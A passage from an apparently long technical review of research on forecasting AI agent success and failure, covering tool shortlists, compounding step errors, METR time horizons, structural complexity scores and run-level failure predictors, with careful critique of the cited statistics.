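| 30 closest to the request | 13.5% | 11.3% |
| 60 closest to the request | 27.7% | 24.8% |
| Whatever the model searches for as it works | 36.9% | 25.5% |
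| All of them | 55.3% | 41.8% |

In this experiment, both models did best with the longest list. The search program could find tools related to the request, but it often missed the tools needed for intermediate steps.

Repantis and colleagues studied the trade-off more directly on 120 requests that each need one of 370 tools. The agent can succeed only if the right tool is on the shortlist and the model then chooses it:

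```
P(right tool chosen) = P(on the list) × P(chosen, if on the list)
```

A longer list increases the first factor and may reduce the second. The team compared lists of fixed length with an adaptive method, in which a small program decided how many of the top search results to show for each request. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then chose from the list.

| Tools shown | Right tool on the list | Chosen, if on the list | Overall |
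|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average (adaptive) | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

Repantis and colleagues emphasise the improvement from 87.1% to 93.1% and conclude that shorter lists help the model choose, but the two percentages cover different requests. The adaptive method left the right tool off the list more often, probably on the harder requests. Overall, the list of five did slightly better, by only about two requests out of 120. On the 23 requests where the right tool came second to fifth in the search results, the model chose correctly 60.9% of the time with the list of five and about 48% of the time with the adaptive list.

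Their proposed metric for shortlists has a related weakness. It is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio between the observed success rate and the rate expected from a random list of the same length, where success means only that the right tool is on the list. One random tool out of 370 would be the right one 0.27% of the time, so the one-tool list scores log2(65.0 / 0.27), or about 7.9. The adaptive lists score about 7.0 and the list of five about 6.0. But the agent chose the right tool most often with the list of five and least often with the one-tool list, so the metric ranks the lists in exactly the wrong order. Correcting for chance raises the scores of short lists, but a user cares only about whether the agent picks the right tool.

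How the search program chooses the shortlist matters more than the shortlist's length. *ToolChoiceConfusion* (Suresh Babu and Iyer, 2026) tested four models on 102 synthetic tasks involving calendars, email and files. The 100 tools included near-duplicates such as search_emails and search_email_ids, and the study compared six rules for choosing which tools the model sees at each step.

| Tools shown at each step | Average number | Tasks completed | Wrong calls per task |
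|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 83% | 1.25 |
| The ten that share most keywords with the task | 10 | 72% | 1.93 |
| All that have the inputs they need | 5.7 | 65% | 1.98 |
| The five that share most keywords with the task | 5 | 61% | 2.36 |
| All on the shortest route to the goal | 1.9 | 99% | 0.03 |
| The next one on that route | 1 | 99% | 0.01 |

Success fell as the list shrank from 100 tools to 5, then jumped to 99% with about two. No simple function of the number of tools shown would predict this pattern well. Wrong calls were also rarely dangerous. Even with all 100 tools, the models sent, changed, shared or deleted something too early only about three times per hundred tasks.

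The 99% result owes much to the filter, which is given the goal and what each tool requires and produces, so it can calculate the route itself. When it shows only one tool, the model only has to fill in the arguments. Few real tools have such complete descriptions, and many requests don't have such a clearly defined goal. The filter's benefit also depends on the model. Claude Sonnet 4 completed every task even with all 100 tools, so the filter mainly reduced its token use. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the filter raised the share of tasks completed from 48% to 94%.

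## Task length and structure as predictors before a run

In both TOOLMATH and Guardian Agent Bench, failure rose more steeply with task length than with the number of tools. Length is a plausible cause of failure because every extra step gives the agent another chance to make a mistake. A developer who can estimate a task's length, or how its steps depend on each other, might therefore be able to forecast the chance of success before the agent starts.

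### How small errors compound

Suppose that each step succeeds with probability p, that the steps are independent, and that one failed step ruins the run. The chance of getting through n steps is then p multiplied by itself n times:

```
P(success) = p^n
```

If p, the chance of getting each step right, is 0.99, the refund assistant completes all four of its steps 96% of the time. The chance of completing every step falls to 82% for 20 steps, 50% for 69 steps and 37% for 100 steps.

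The same idea works with time in place of steps. A constant hazard means that the risk of a fatal mistake is the same in every minute, however far the run has got. The chance of success then halves with each additional stretch of length h, which is called the half-life:

```
S(t) = 2^(-t/h)
```

Setting S(t) to 0.8 and solving gives t = h × log2(1/0.8), or about 0.32h. Other success rates work the same way.

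| Success rate wanted | Longest task, as a share of h | If h is one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60 minutes |
| 80% | 0.32 | 19 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 9 minutes |
| 99% | 0.014 | 52 seconds |

If this model were right, a developer could measure an agent's success rate at one length and calculate it for all the others.

### Where the assumptions fail

Agents can often repair their mistakes. If the refund assistant mistypes an order number, read_order returns an error and the assistant can try again. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 1% of steps but fixes 80% of those mistakes. Only 0.2% of steps then cause the task to fail, so the agent's chance of completing 100 steps is 82%, compared with 37% if it fixed none. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) attributes part of the recent progress on long tasks to models adapting better to their mistakes.

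Steps also differ in difficulty. A task with 99 trivial steps and one step that succeeds 37% of the time has the same chance of success as a task with 100 steps that each succeed 99% of the time. Adding ten more trivial steps to the first task would not change its chance of success, but adding ten more 99% steps to the second would lower its chance to 33%.

The third problem is that errors are correlated. If the refund assistant misunderstands the shop's policy, it will probably get every decision that depends on it wrong. Whole tasks can also be easy or hard for a particular agent. Suppose half the tasks are routine, with 99.9% success per step, and half are difficult, with 95%. The average success rate is 79% on 10-step tasks and 46% on 100-step tasks. Someone who saw only the 79% and assumed that all tasks were equally difficult would predict 10% for 100 steps.

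The experiments with tool lists allow a rough check of the compounding formula. When GPT-4o-mini had only the tools it needed, it answered 88% of the TOOLMATH questions that took two calls, or about 94% per call. Compounding that rate predicts 83%, 77%, 73% and 68% for three to six calls, fairly close to the actual 82%, 83%, 72% and 60%. The formula does much worse on Guardian Agent Bench, where Claude Opus 4.5's one-turn score would compound to about 26 at seven turns, half its actual score.

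### Task length in human time

The best-known data on task length come from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a task's length as the time a human expert needs to complete it. For most tasks, METR measures this by paying skilled professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. It then gives each task to an agent six times and fits a logistic curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of human time. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the predicted chance of success is 50%, and the 80% horizon is defined the same way. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

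In *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that a constant hazard could explain METR's results. Under this model, an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a human would need for the task, so the 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. Ord suggested that longer tasks may contain more subtasks, and that failing any one of them can make the whole task fail. He left open whether the pattern would hold for other kinds of work.

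The time a task takes a person is a different measure from the number of steps an agent takes. METR notes that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. An agent may write a program in one go that a person would build up gradually. Repetition doesn't make a task longer either, since METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, a refund assistant that handles a thousand parcels overnight takes about 4,000 steps, but each task is still only a few minutes long.

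### Is the hazard constant?

In METR's early data, success appears to fall roughly exponentially with task length. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a review of 27 papers, summarises the data as nearly 100% success on tasks that take people under about four minutes and less than 10% on tasks over about four hours. If an agent's success rate halved with each additional hour of task length, it would succeed 95% of the time at four minutes and 6% at four hours. Other declining curves would also fit two such approximate points. The review concludes that failure compounds non-linearly with task length, but this doesn't settle whether the decline is exponential, since p^n, the chance of completing n independent steps that each succeed with probability p, is non-linear too.

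The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is a sharper test of whether the hazard is constant. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes and 25 minutes. A constant hazard implies an 80% horizon of 44 minutes, or 0.32 of the 50% horizon, but the ratio was 0.18. METR's first estimates for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours and about one hour, a ratio of 0.07. These models therefore failed more often on fairly short tasks, or less often on long ones, than a constant hazard implies.

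These ratios are approximate. METR reads both horizons off the same fitted curve, so they are not independent measurements. A logistic curve fitted to perfect constant-hazard data should still give a ratio of about a quarter or more, which suggests that the choice of curve doesn't explain the whole gap. But in March 2026, after publishing both pairs of figures, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, which limits how strongly a fitted curve responds to the data. Too much regularisation can flatten the curve and exaggerate the gap.

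METR's repeated runs are stronger evidence because they don't depend on the fitted curve. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. This would be very unlikely if every task of a given length were equally hard. With a half-life of 2 hours 17 minutes, a 90-minute task has a 63% chance of success, so six successes in six runs should happen about 7% of the time for a 90-minute task and less than 1% of the time for a 3-hour task.

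So one task can be much harder for an agent than another of the same length. Mixing easy and hard tasks also produces the slow decline in the horizon ratios, as in the example with routine and difficult tasks. A step count may therefore predict an agent's average performance over many tasks well but its performance on a particular task poorly.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a further departure from the simple model by reanalysing results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Fithian let the data determine how difficulty varies with the logarithm of human time, rather than assuming a steady rise. Difficulty for the AI systems hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but the relationship was close to linear elsewhere. Under a constant hazard with GPT-5's half-life, the failure rate should rise from 1% to 14% over that range. The flat stretch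 might partly reflect differences between the sets of tasks that METR combined. It also means that a small change in ability could move an 80% horizon of 25 minutes a long way.

Some evidence also suggests that the hazard rises during a run. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research on web agents in which success rates fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came after a longer history of interactions. The agents lost track of the goal or repeated themselves, even though the information they needed was still in the context. Because the task stayed the same, its difficulty can't explain the drop. A rising hazard would make success fall faster than exponentially, while differences between tasks make average success fall more slowly. These effects could partly cancel out, so a good exponential fit wouldn't prove that the hazard is constant.

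The kind of failure may also change with task length. In *What Makes a Good LLM Agent for Real-world Penetration Testing?*, Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 200 failed attempts by agents to break into test systems. On tasks that usually took one to three steps, they judged that better tools or documentation would fix 68% of the failures. On a simulated company network, where attacks took five to ten steps, they judged that 79% would persist, because the agents committed too early to a bad line of attack or forgot passwords they had found.

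The 68% is a judgement based on records of failed runs and seems optimistic as a forecast. When Deng and colleagues gave one agent the missing documentation, its completion rate on the short tasks rose from 27% to 38%, so about 15% of its failures disappeared. The tasks also differed in type as well as length, since the short ones were attacks on websites and the long ones were attacks on networks. Still, if agents fail at short and long tasks for different reasons, a developer can't safely use error rates on short tasks to forecast error rates on long ones.

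### Thresholds that expire

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, which is closer to the recent pace. Suppose a company requires people to do any job longer than an hour, when its agent's 50% horizon is one hour. The agent would fail half of the jobs at that limit. A year later, a new model's horizon would be about 3.3 hours at the slower rate or 8 hours at the faster one. If the hazard is constant, the new model would complete 81% or 92% of one-hour jobs, and the rule would assign people work that the agent could usually do.

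Step limits become outdated in the same way. An agent that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes a 20-step task 82% of the time. With 99.9% success per step, an agent can complete a 200-step task at the same rate. Developers should therefore record the date and model with any step limit, and test the limit again each time they change the model.

By late 2026, much of METR's original test had become too easy for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which uses METR's data as of October, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of about 4.9 hours, with a 95% interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reports about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. One reason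 is that long tasks are scarce and expensive to time. According to METR (2026), people had been timed on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

Errors in the human times affect the level of the horizons more than their growth. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that doubling times moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. METR's data are therefore more reliable for judging whether agents are improving than for judging whether an agent can handle a four-hour job.

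METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November. Newsroom America reports that it adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, and that models did worse where the work required judgement. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. The time a task takes a human doesn't capture this kind of difficulty alone, and neither does the number of steps.

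### Horizons at work

Benchmark horizons may also be far too long for ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares them with data from inside OpenAI and Google. For the same models, the 80% horizon estimated from METR's benchmark was 33 times the one measured at OpenAI and 41 times the one at Google. In a separate comparison, Naam estimates that the best models had an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September and calls this 133 times OpenAI's figure, which would be about 12 minutes.

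Naam's benchmark figures are extrapolated from a general index of AI capability, not measured by METR, so the exact ratios should be treated with caution. Part of the gap may also come from tasks that nobody could complete as given. If a fifth of the jobs employees give an agent are impossible or lack essential information, no agent can reach 80% success at any task length. METR avoids this problem by giving its tasks clear instructions and automatic scoring, and it acknowledges that agents do worse on messier work.

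OpenAI's own report on this work, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimates that in October agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Under a constant hazard, an 80% horizon of 12 minutes implies a half-life of 37 minutes, so agents would complete only about 3% of three-hour tasks. Success also depended heavily on the type of work, at 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code that serves models. A forecast based only on task length would miss this difference.

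### Scoring the structure of a solution

A count of steps also doesn't show which steps depend on others. In the refund run, find_customer and search_policy can run at the same time, but track_parcel needs the result of read_order. A mistake at the start of a chain can spoil every step after it, so it may do much more harm than a mistake in a call whose result no other step uses.

*Beyond Accuracy* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tries to measure this with two scores named after terms in Cognitive Load Theory, a theory of human learning. "Intrinsic load" is the structural complexity of the path to the solution. The paper derives it from a Tool Interaction Graph, which represents how the tools on that path work together. "Extraneous load" is the difficulty caused by an ambiguous task description. For the refund run, the graph could have a box for each of the five calls and an arrow wherever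 one call uses another's result. If the customer had written only "it never came", the graph would be the same but the extraneous load would be higher.

To test the idea, Wang and colleagues built ToolLoad-Bench, a benchmark that lets them adjust each task's load. As the load increased, each model's performance dropped sharply at a point that differed between models. A constant hazard wouldn't predict this result either, since it implies a gradual decline. They also report that the framework's predictions were highly calibrated, meaning that tasks with, say, a predicted success rate of 70% succeeded about 70% of the time.

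That is encouraging, but calibration is a fairly weak requirement for a structural metric. A forecast that gave every task the benchmark's average success rate would also be calibrated, but it couldn't tell tasks apart. The sharp drops suggest that the load score can. However, Wang and colleagues designed the tasks around the score, so good results on them don't establish that it would work on tasks written by other people, or that it predicts failures better than a simple count of the calls in the solution.

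Computing the score also requires knowing the solution in advance. A benchmark's designer knows it, but the shop doesn't know whether a customer's message will lead to four steps or twelve. A developer could draw the graph of a fixed workflow before deployment, but would have to guess the route of an agent that chooses its own, and the forecast would be no better than that guess.

### A regression on 260 configurations

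Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, made the most direct attempt to predict success from structural metrics. They tested nine models on tasks from six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team: agents that work separately, agents that debate with each other, agents under a coordinator, and a hybrid of the last two. One model was no longer available for two of the benchmarks, which left 260 combinations of model, team and benchmark. Computing budgets were matched across all combinations, and those on the same benchmark used the same tools.

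They then fitted a regression with 20 parameters to the success rates:

```
success = 0.430
        + 0.126 × model capability
        + 0.166 × log(1 + tools)
        + 0.250 × single-agent success
        - 0.236 × single-agent success × log(1 + agents)
        - 0.096 × efficiency × tools
        + 14 smaller or less certain terms
```

The predictors are on a common scale, so each number gives the change in success for a typical change in the predictor. The terms left out include the number of messages between agents, the extra computation a team needs, and how much agents duplicate each other's work.

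The most surprising result is the positive term for tools. A typical increase in the logarithm of the tool count was associated with a success rate about 17 percentage points higher, probably for reasons that have little to do with tools.

| Benchmark | Tools | Average success of a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 2 | 34% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research on the web) | 3 | 32% |
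| PlanCraft (planning in the game Minecraft) | 4 | 57% |
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 5 | 35% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 7 | 52% |
| Workbench (office tasks) | 16 | 63% |

Each benchmark has a single tool count, so the regression can't separate the effect of having 16 tools from everything else that distinguishes office tasks from web research. There are 260 success rates but only six tool counts. Ordinary significance tests treat all 260 as independent evidence and give a p-value below 0.001 for tools. Kim and colleagues also calculated cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for similarity between results from the same benchmark. With these, neither tools (p = 0.172) nor efficiency × tools (p = 0.205, up from 0.002) is significant.

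The most robust finding is that teams of agents help less when a single agent already does well. Kim and colleagues put the turning point at a single-agent success rate of about 45%. The main term for single-agent success is still significant with cluster-robust errors (p = 0.004), but its interaction with the number of agents is not (p = 0.105). Single-agent success isn't a structural metric, since a developer has to run the agent to measure it.

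"Efficiency" is more problematic as a predictor because it is partly calculated from the outcome it is supposed to predict. Kim and colleagues define it as the success rate divided by the relative number of turns. Like the other coordination measures, it also has only one value for each kind of team, so it is hard to distinguish from a label for the kind of team.

The extra terms improve the forecasts very little. Kim and colleagues repeatedly fitted the regression to four fifths of the configurations and tested it on the rest.

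| Predictors in the model | Parameters | R² on the data used for fitting | R² on held-out configurations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, number of tools, number of agents | 4 | 0.405 | 0.360 |
| Plus coordination measures | 10 | 0.428 | 0.363 |
| Plus single-agent success | 11 | 0.429 | 0.358 |
| Plus interactions | 20 | 0.463 | 0.373 |

Adding sixteen parameters raises the held-out R² from 0.360 to 0.373, a gain far smaller than the standard deviation of 0.170 across the five tests. The full model also has the highest AIC of the four, at −236.3, although the paper describes it as the best by this measure. AIC penalises extra parameters, and lower values are better. The simplest model therefore predicts about as well as the full one, but even in the simplest model, the tool count may mainly identify the benchmark.

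The regression does better at choosing between teams. It picked the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 20% for a random choice and 54% for a rule based on capability alone. But it had been fitted to other configurations from the same benchmarks. When Kim and colleagues left out a whole benchmark, the regression forecast its success rates poorly. The 87% figure therefore applies when a developer already has results from similar tasks.

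The regression predicted poorly for newer models, even on a familiar benchmark. Kim and colleagues used it to forecast how GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash would do on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three, it predicted that the hybrid team would do best, with 56% success, but the hybrids achieved 39% to 44% and were never the best. The average error over all 15 forecasts was 7.7 percentage points. Guessing 45% every time, roughly the average of the original 260 configurations, would have been off by about 5 points on average.

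Another complexity score, for whole benchmarks, also failed to distinguish the most important cases. It combines how strictly the steps must follow each other, how much the situation changes during the task, and how badly teams of agents had performed. Finance Agent and PlanCraft have similar scores (0.407 and 0.419), but the best team in Finance Agent did 81% better than a single agent, while the worst team in PlanCraft did 70% worse. Kim and colleagues explain that agents can research different aspects of a company in parallel, whereas each action in Minecraft depends on the one before. This distinction seems more useful than the score, which obscures it by averaging it with other factors.

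### Predicting difficulty from the task itself

A structural count should be compared with what a model can learn from the task description alone. Ge and colleagues trained a predictor on coding tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems. It reached an AUROC of 0.841 on tasks it had not seen, and 0.786 when given only the problem statement.

The problem statement accounts for about 84% of the improvement over guessing, which would score 0.5. The full predictor can also use the repository, a correct solution and the tests that check it. A developer with a new bug report has the statement and the repository, but not the solution and usually not the tests. This makes 0.786 the fairer baseline for forecasting before a run, while 0.841 is closer to what someone analysing a finished benchmark could achieve.

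This baseline is hard for structural metrics to beat. A problem statement may show that a bug is vaguely described, that it affects several parts of a program, or that the reporter has already found the cause. An estimate of the number of steps might indirectly reflect some of that information, just as cyclomatic complexity reflected the length of a program.

A fair comparison would test both predictors on the same agents and the same held-out tasks, because an AUROC that pools strong and weak agents can be high just because the predictor distinguishes between the agents. The researchers could then add the structural count to the predictor based on the problem statement and see whether the AUROC rises. For the refund assistant, the equivalent baseline would be a model that predicts failure from the customer's message, and an estimated step count would be useful only if it identified difficult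 requests that the baseline missed.

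## Step counts during a run and the difficulty of the task

A forecast made before a run can't use information from the run itself. Once the agent has started, the scaffold can count its steps, and a long run seems a natural warning sign of failure. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (Majgaonkar, Fei and colleagues, 2025) compared successful and failed runs of three coding agents on two versions of SWE-bench. Failed runs were 12.6% to 82.5% longer on average, and the paper suggests that stopping runs early could save computing on attempts that would fail anyway.

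Outside coding, whether failed runs take more steps than successful ones depends partly on how a benchmark ends a run. *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,000 runs by five models on four benchmarks of tool use. Failed runs took more steps than successful ones on three of the benchmarks, for example 5.2 against 2.7 on questions that need several facts from Wikipedia. On the fourth, they took fewer, 9.6 against 11.5. That benchmark ends a round as soon as the model does anything other than call a tool, so an agent that gives up early fails after few steps.

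Neither comparison took account of how hard the tasks were.

### One set of runs, two opposite answers

In *Beyond Resolution Rates*, Mehtiyev and Assunção (2026) analysed 9,374 runs by 19 coding agents built from 8 scaffolds and 14 models. Nearly every agent attempted each of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified once, so the runs can be compared in two ways.

All 19 agents took longer on their failed runs than on their successful ones, by 14% to 112%. But when different agents attempted the same problem, the successful ones tended to take more steps. Across the 416 problems that some agents solved and others did not, successful agents averaged 44.0 steps and unsuccessful agents averaged 39.6. Successful agents took more steps on 263 of these problems.

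An invented example with two agents and four tasks shows how both results can be true.

| Invented task | Careful agent | Hasty agent |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 steps, solved | 10 steps, solved |
| B | 30 steps, solved | 20 steps, failed |
| C | 40 steps, solved | 30 steps, failed |
| D | 60 steps, failed | 50 steps, failed |

The careful agent averages 30 steps when it succeeds and 60 when it fails, and the hasty agent averages 10 and about 33. Failures are longer for both agents because they take more steps on harder tasks and fail them more often. But on B and C, the only tasks with mixed results, the successful run is 10 steps longer than the failed one, because the careful agent takes more steps on every task and is the better agent. The real data fit the explanation about task difficulty well, since all 19 agents took more steps on problems that fewer agents solved.

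Comparing agents on the same problem controls for difficulty but not for the agents' ability, so it doesn't show that extra steps help. If better agents take more steps, perhaps because they run more tests, successful runs will be longer even if the extra steps achieve nothing.

Shi and Assunção (2026), in *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?*, measured how much model ability matters in such comparisons, using seven more recent models on the same benchmark. They paired failed and successful runs on the same problem. A score based only on which model was running ranked 72% of the pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 61% for monitors that read the run. Those monitors were right on 68% to 69% of pairs when the weaker model had failed, but on only 42%, worse than guessing, when the stronger model had failed. They therefore seem to have mostly detected which model was running.

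Run length followed the same pattern as in the invented table. Adding the length of the run so far to a predictor based on the model's identity raised the AUROC across all problems from 0.57 to 0.61, but lowered it within problems from 0.72 to 0.65. Length helped to identify hard problems but was misleading about which run of a given problem had failed.

### Small patches that no agent found

Patch size, the number of lines that a correct fix changes, is another common structural measure of difficulty. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that it correlated moderately with difficulty (an absolute rank correlation of about 0.38). However, 12 of the 55 problems that all 19 agents failed to solve need changes to at most ten lines in a single file. Human annotators had estimated that four of these 12 would take less than 15 minutes and the rest less than an hour, so estimates of human time didn't predict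 these failures either.

One of these problems concerns matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On some high-resolution screens, it doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded the figure. The correct fix is three lines in the code that saves figures. The best agent took 61 steps and found the right file, but then edited four others that control the display. In ten of the 12 problems, the best agent similarly misjudged where to make changes or how much to change. The benchmark may be partly responsible for some of these failures, because a fix that removes the symptom can still fail its tests. Newer models may have solved some of the problems since.

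The researchers compared the 12 unsolved problems with 25 that every agent solved and that have equally small patches. Of the 90 features they checked, five differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. But the strongest difference is unlikely to be due to chance. A correct fix had to make an average of 2.4 failing tests pass in the unsolved problems and 1.2 in the solved ones. A developer with a new bug report usually doesn't have those tests or the patch.

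### Reading before editing

Runs with nearly the same number of steps can also be very different. On one problem from Django, a web framework, two agents with the same scaffold took 37 and 36 actions. The agent using Claude 4 Sonnet explored the code, reproduced the bug, made one edit and tested it. The agent using GPT-4 edited the code repeatedly, producing 28 syntax errors, and never ran the project's tests.

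Mehtiyev and Assunção therefore looked at the order in which agents read, edit and test. Agents that waited longer before their first edit solved more problems (a rank correlation of 0.68), and those that spent more of their first ten steps editing solved fewer (−0.78). Agents that devoted more of their steps to testing also solved more (0.50), although one solved 78% of the problems while hardly testing. They consider these patterns more reliable than run length and suggest that a monitor could flag agents that edit too soon.

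These patterns avoid the reversal that makes length hard to interpret. But the correlations compare 19 agents, not individual runs, and each agent kept the same habits whatever the task. An agent that used Claude 3 Opus started editing at once on every problem, while one that used Claude 4 Sonnet waited until about the tenth step. A monitor that flagged early edits would flag nearly all of the first agent's runs and hardly any of the second's. The developer would learn that the first agent is weak, which its success rate already showed. Testing whether reading first helps would require making the same model do it on some runs and not on others.

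### How much the scaffold can explain

Tool lists, code branches and prompts belong to the scaffold. If the scaffold hardly affects success, metrics that describe it can't predict much. In the same 19 agents, changing the model shifted the success rate by up to 51.5 percentage points within the SWE-agent scaffold and 31.5 within OpenHands. Changing the scaffold shifted it by 19.4 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 3.8 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 for Claude Opus 4.5. SWE-agent's prompt has about 350 characters and OpenHands' has 5,602, yet Claude 4 Sonnet solved nearly as many problems with the shorter prompt.

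The contrast is partly due to which agents were available. The models range from GPT-4 to much newer ones, while the scaffolds were all ones a team thought good enough to submit to a public leaderboard. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger scaffold effect with a recent model. On 7,102 shared tasks, Qwen3.5 solved 47.3% with SWE-agent and 33.2% with OpenHands. The scaffold can therefore still matter a great deal for some models, and structural metrics might help explain why, but neither study tested whether a scaffold's complexity accounts for the difference.

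### Same task, same model

Researchers have to hold both the task and the model fixed to test whether a monitor can recognise a run that is going wrong. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) did this in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, using data in which one model attempts the same task several times. They call each model-task combination a unit.

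The paper illustrates the problem with two Django tasks that one agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved the easier task nine times and the harder one once. A predictor that ignores the run itself could give every run its task's failure rate, which is 0.1 for the easier task and 0.9 for the harder one. Pairing each of the ten failed runs with each of the ten successful runs gives 100 pairs for the AUROC.

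| Failed run | Successful run | Pairs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Easier task | 9 × 9 = 81 | All ranked correctly |
| Easier task | Harder task | 1 × 1 = 1 | Ranked wrongly |
| Either task | Same task | 9 + 9 = 18 | All tied, so each counts as half |

The AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, which looks excellent. Within each task it is 0.50, because the predictor gives all ten runs the same score. In general,

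```
pooled AUROC = w × within-task AUROC + (1 - w) × cross-unit AUROC
```

where w is the share of pairs in which both runs come from the same unit. Here w is 0.18. It shrinks quickly as a benchmark grows, because each run can then be paired with runs from many other tasks. In the data that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was less than 0.0007. A monitor that ranked every same-unit pair perfectly would therefore gain less than 0.0004 in pooled AUROC over one that guessed. A pooled score can hardly show at all whether a monitor recognises failing runs.

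Their largest dataset has 80,036 runs of SWE-agent with three Llama 3 models, and 83% of the runs failed. They trained predictors on features such as message length, error words, repetition and the variety of tools used.

| What the predictor used | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 steps of the run | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 steps | 0.686 | 0.543 |
| First 10 steps | 0.722 | 0.599 |
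| First 20 steps | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Only the results of other runs in the same unit | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The predictor in the last row uses no information from the run, yet it has by far the highest pooled score. It assigns the same failure rate to every run in a unit, so its within-task score is exactly 0.5. A second set contains 67,074 runs of OpenHands with Qwen3-Coder. In that set, within-task AUROC stayed between 0.49 and 0.50 from the second step to the twentieth, while pooled AUROC was about 0.66.

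The researchers also tested run length alone, using a set of runs in which a model attempted each of 500 tasks ten times. The amount of text in a run after one, three, five or ten steps predicted failure fairly well across tasks. Between runs of the same task, however, its AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, barely above chance. This is strong evidence against using early length as a warning sign, but it doesn't rule out the weaker claim that a run that has gone on far longer than usual for its task is probably stuck.

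Srinivasan and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and scaffold. After 20,000 tokens, within-task AUROC was around 0.50 in all four. Nearly half of the runs are the same Qwen3-Coder data, so the two studies are only partly independent, but the result was the same in the other runs. Their predictors counted edits, test runs, repeated commands and files inspected. These counts don't record the exact order of actions, but they should detect an agent that edits unusually early. By 20,000 tokens, the agent had run a test in 88% of the Qwen3-Coder runs and made an edit in 33%, so there were some differences in behaviour to measure.

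Outside coding, too, hard tasks can be mistaken for bad runs. In customer service tasks, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues calculate that knowing only each unit's failure rate would give a pooled AUROC between 0.94 and 0.98. In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) reconstructed a published method that uses a model's internal state after only four tokens to predict whether it will solve a maths problem. The method's pooled AUROC was 0.849, but its AUROC within problems was 0.496.

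### How far the parallel with program size goes

Task difficulty seems to confound the relationship between step counts and failure, much as program size confounded the relationship between code metrics and faults. In the telecommunications study by El Emam and colleagues, large classes scored high on most metrics and also had more faults. Similarly, agents take more steps on hard tasks and fail them more often. In both cases, most of the correlation disappears when researchers hold size or difficulty fixed.

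Unlike lines of code, which anyone can count, difficulty has to be estimated. The predictor that scored 0.945 requires the results of other runs of the same task by the same model, but for a new task a developer may have only the description. In the two large sets of runs, a simple predictor based on the problem's text and the repository's name had a pooled AUROC of only 0.60 and 0.62, lower than the predictors that used the first few steps. (The more elaborate predictor by Ge and colleagues did better from the problem statement alone, but on different data.) Early steps can therefore help estimate how hard an unfamiliar task is, even if they are little help in judging whether this particular attempt is worse than another would be. Code metrics were rarely needed to estimate program size in this way, because lines of code were just as easy to obtain.

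A task requires the same number of steps in every run, so comparing runs of the same task can't show whether that number affects failure. The near-chance results within tasks are therefore compatible with the earlier evidence that longer tasks fail more often.

A high step count can be a symptom of failure, whereas faults don't usually make a software class large. A monitor that tracks step counts may therefore eventually detect trouble.

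### Late runs and weak agents

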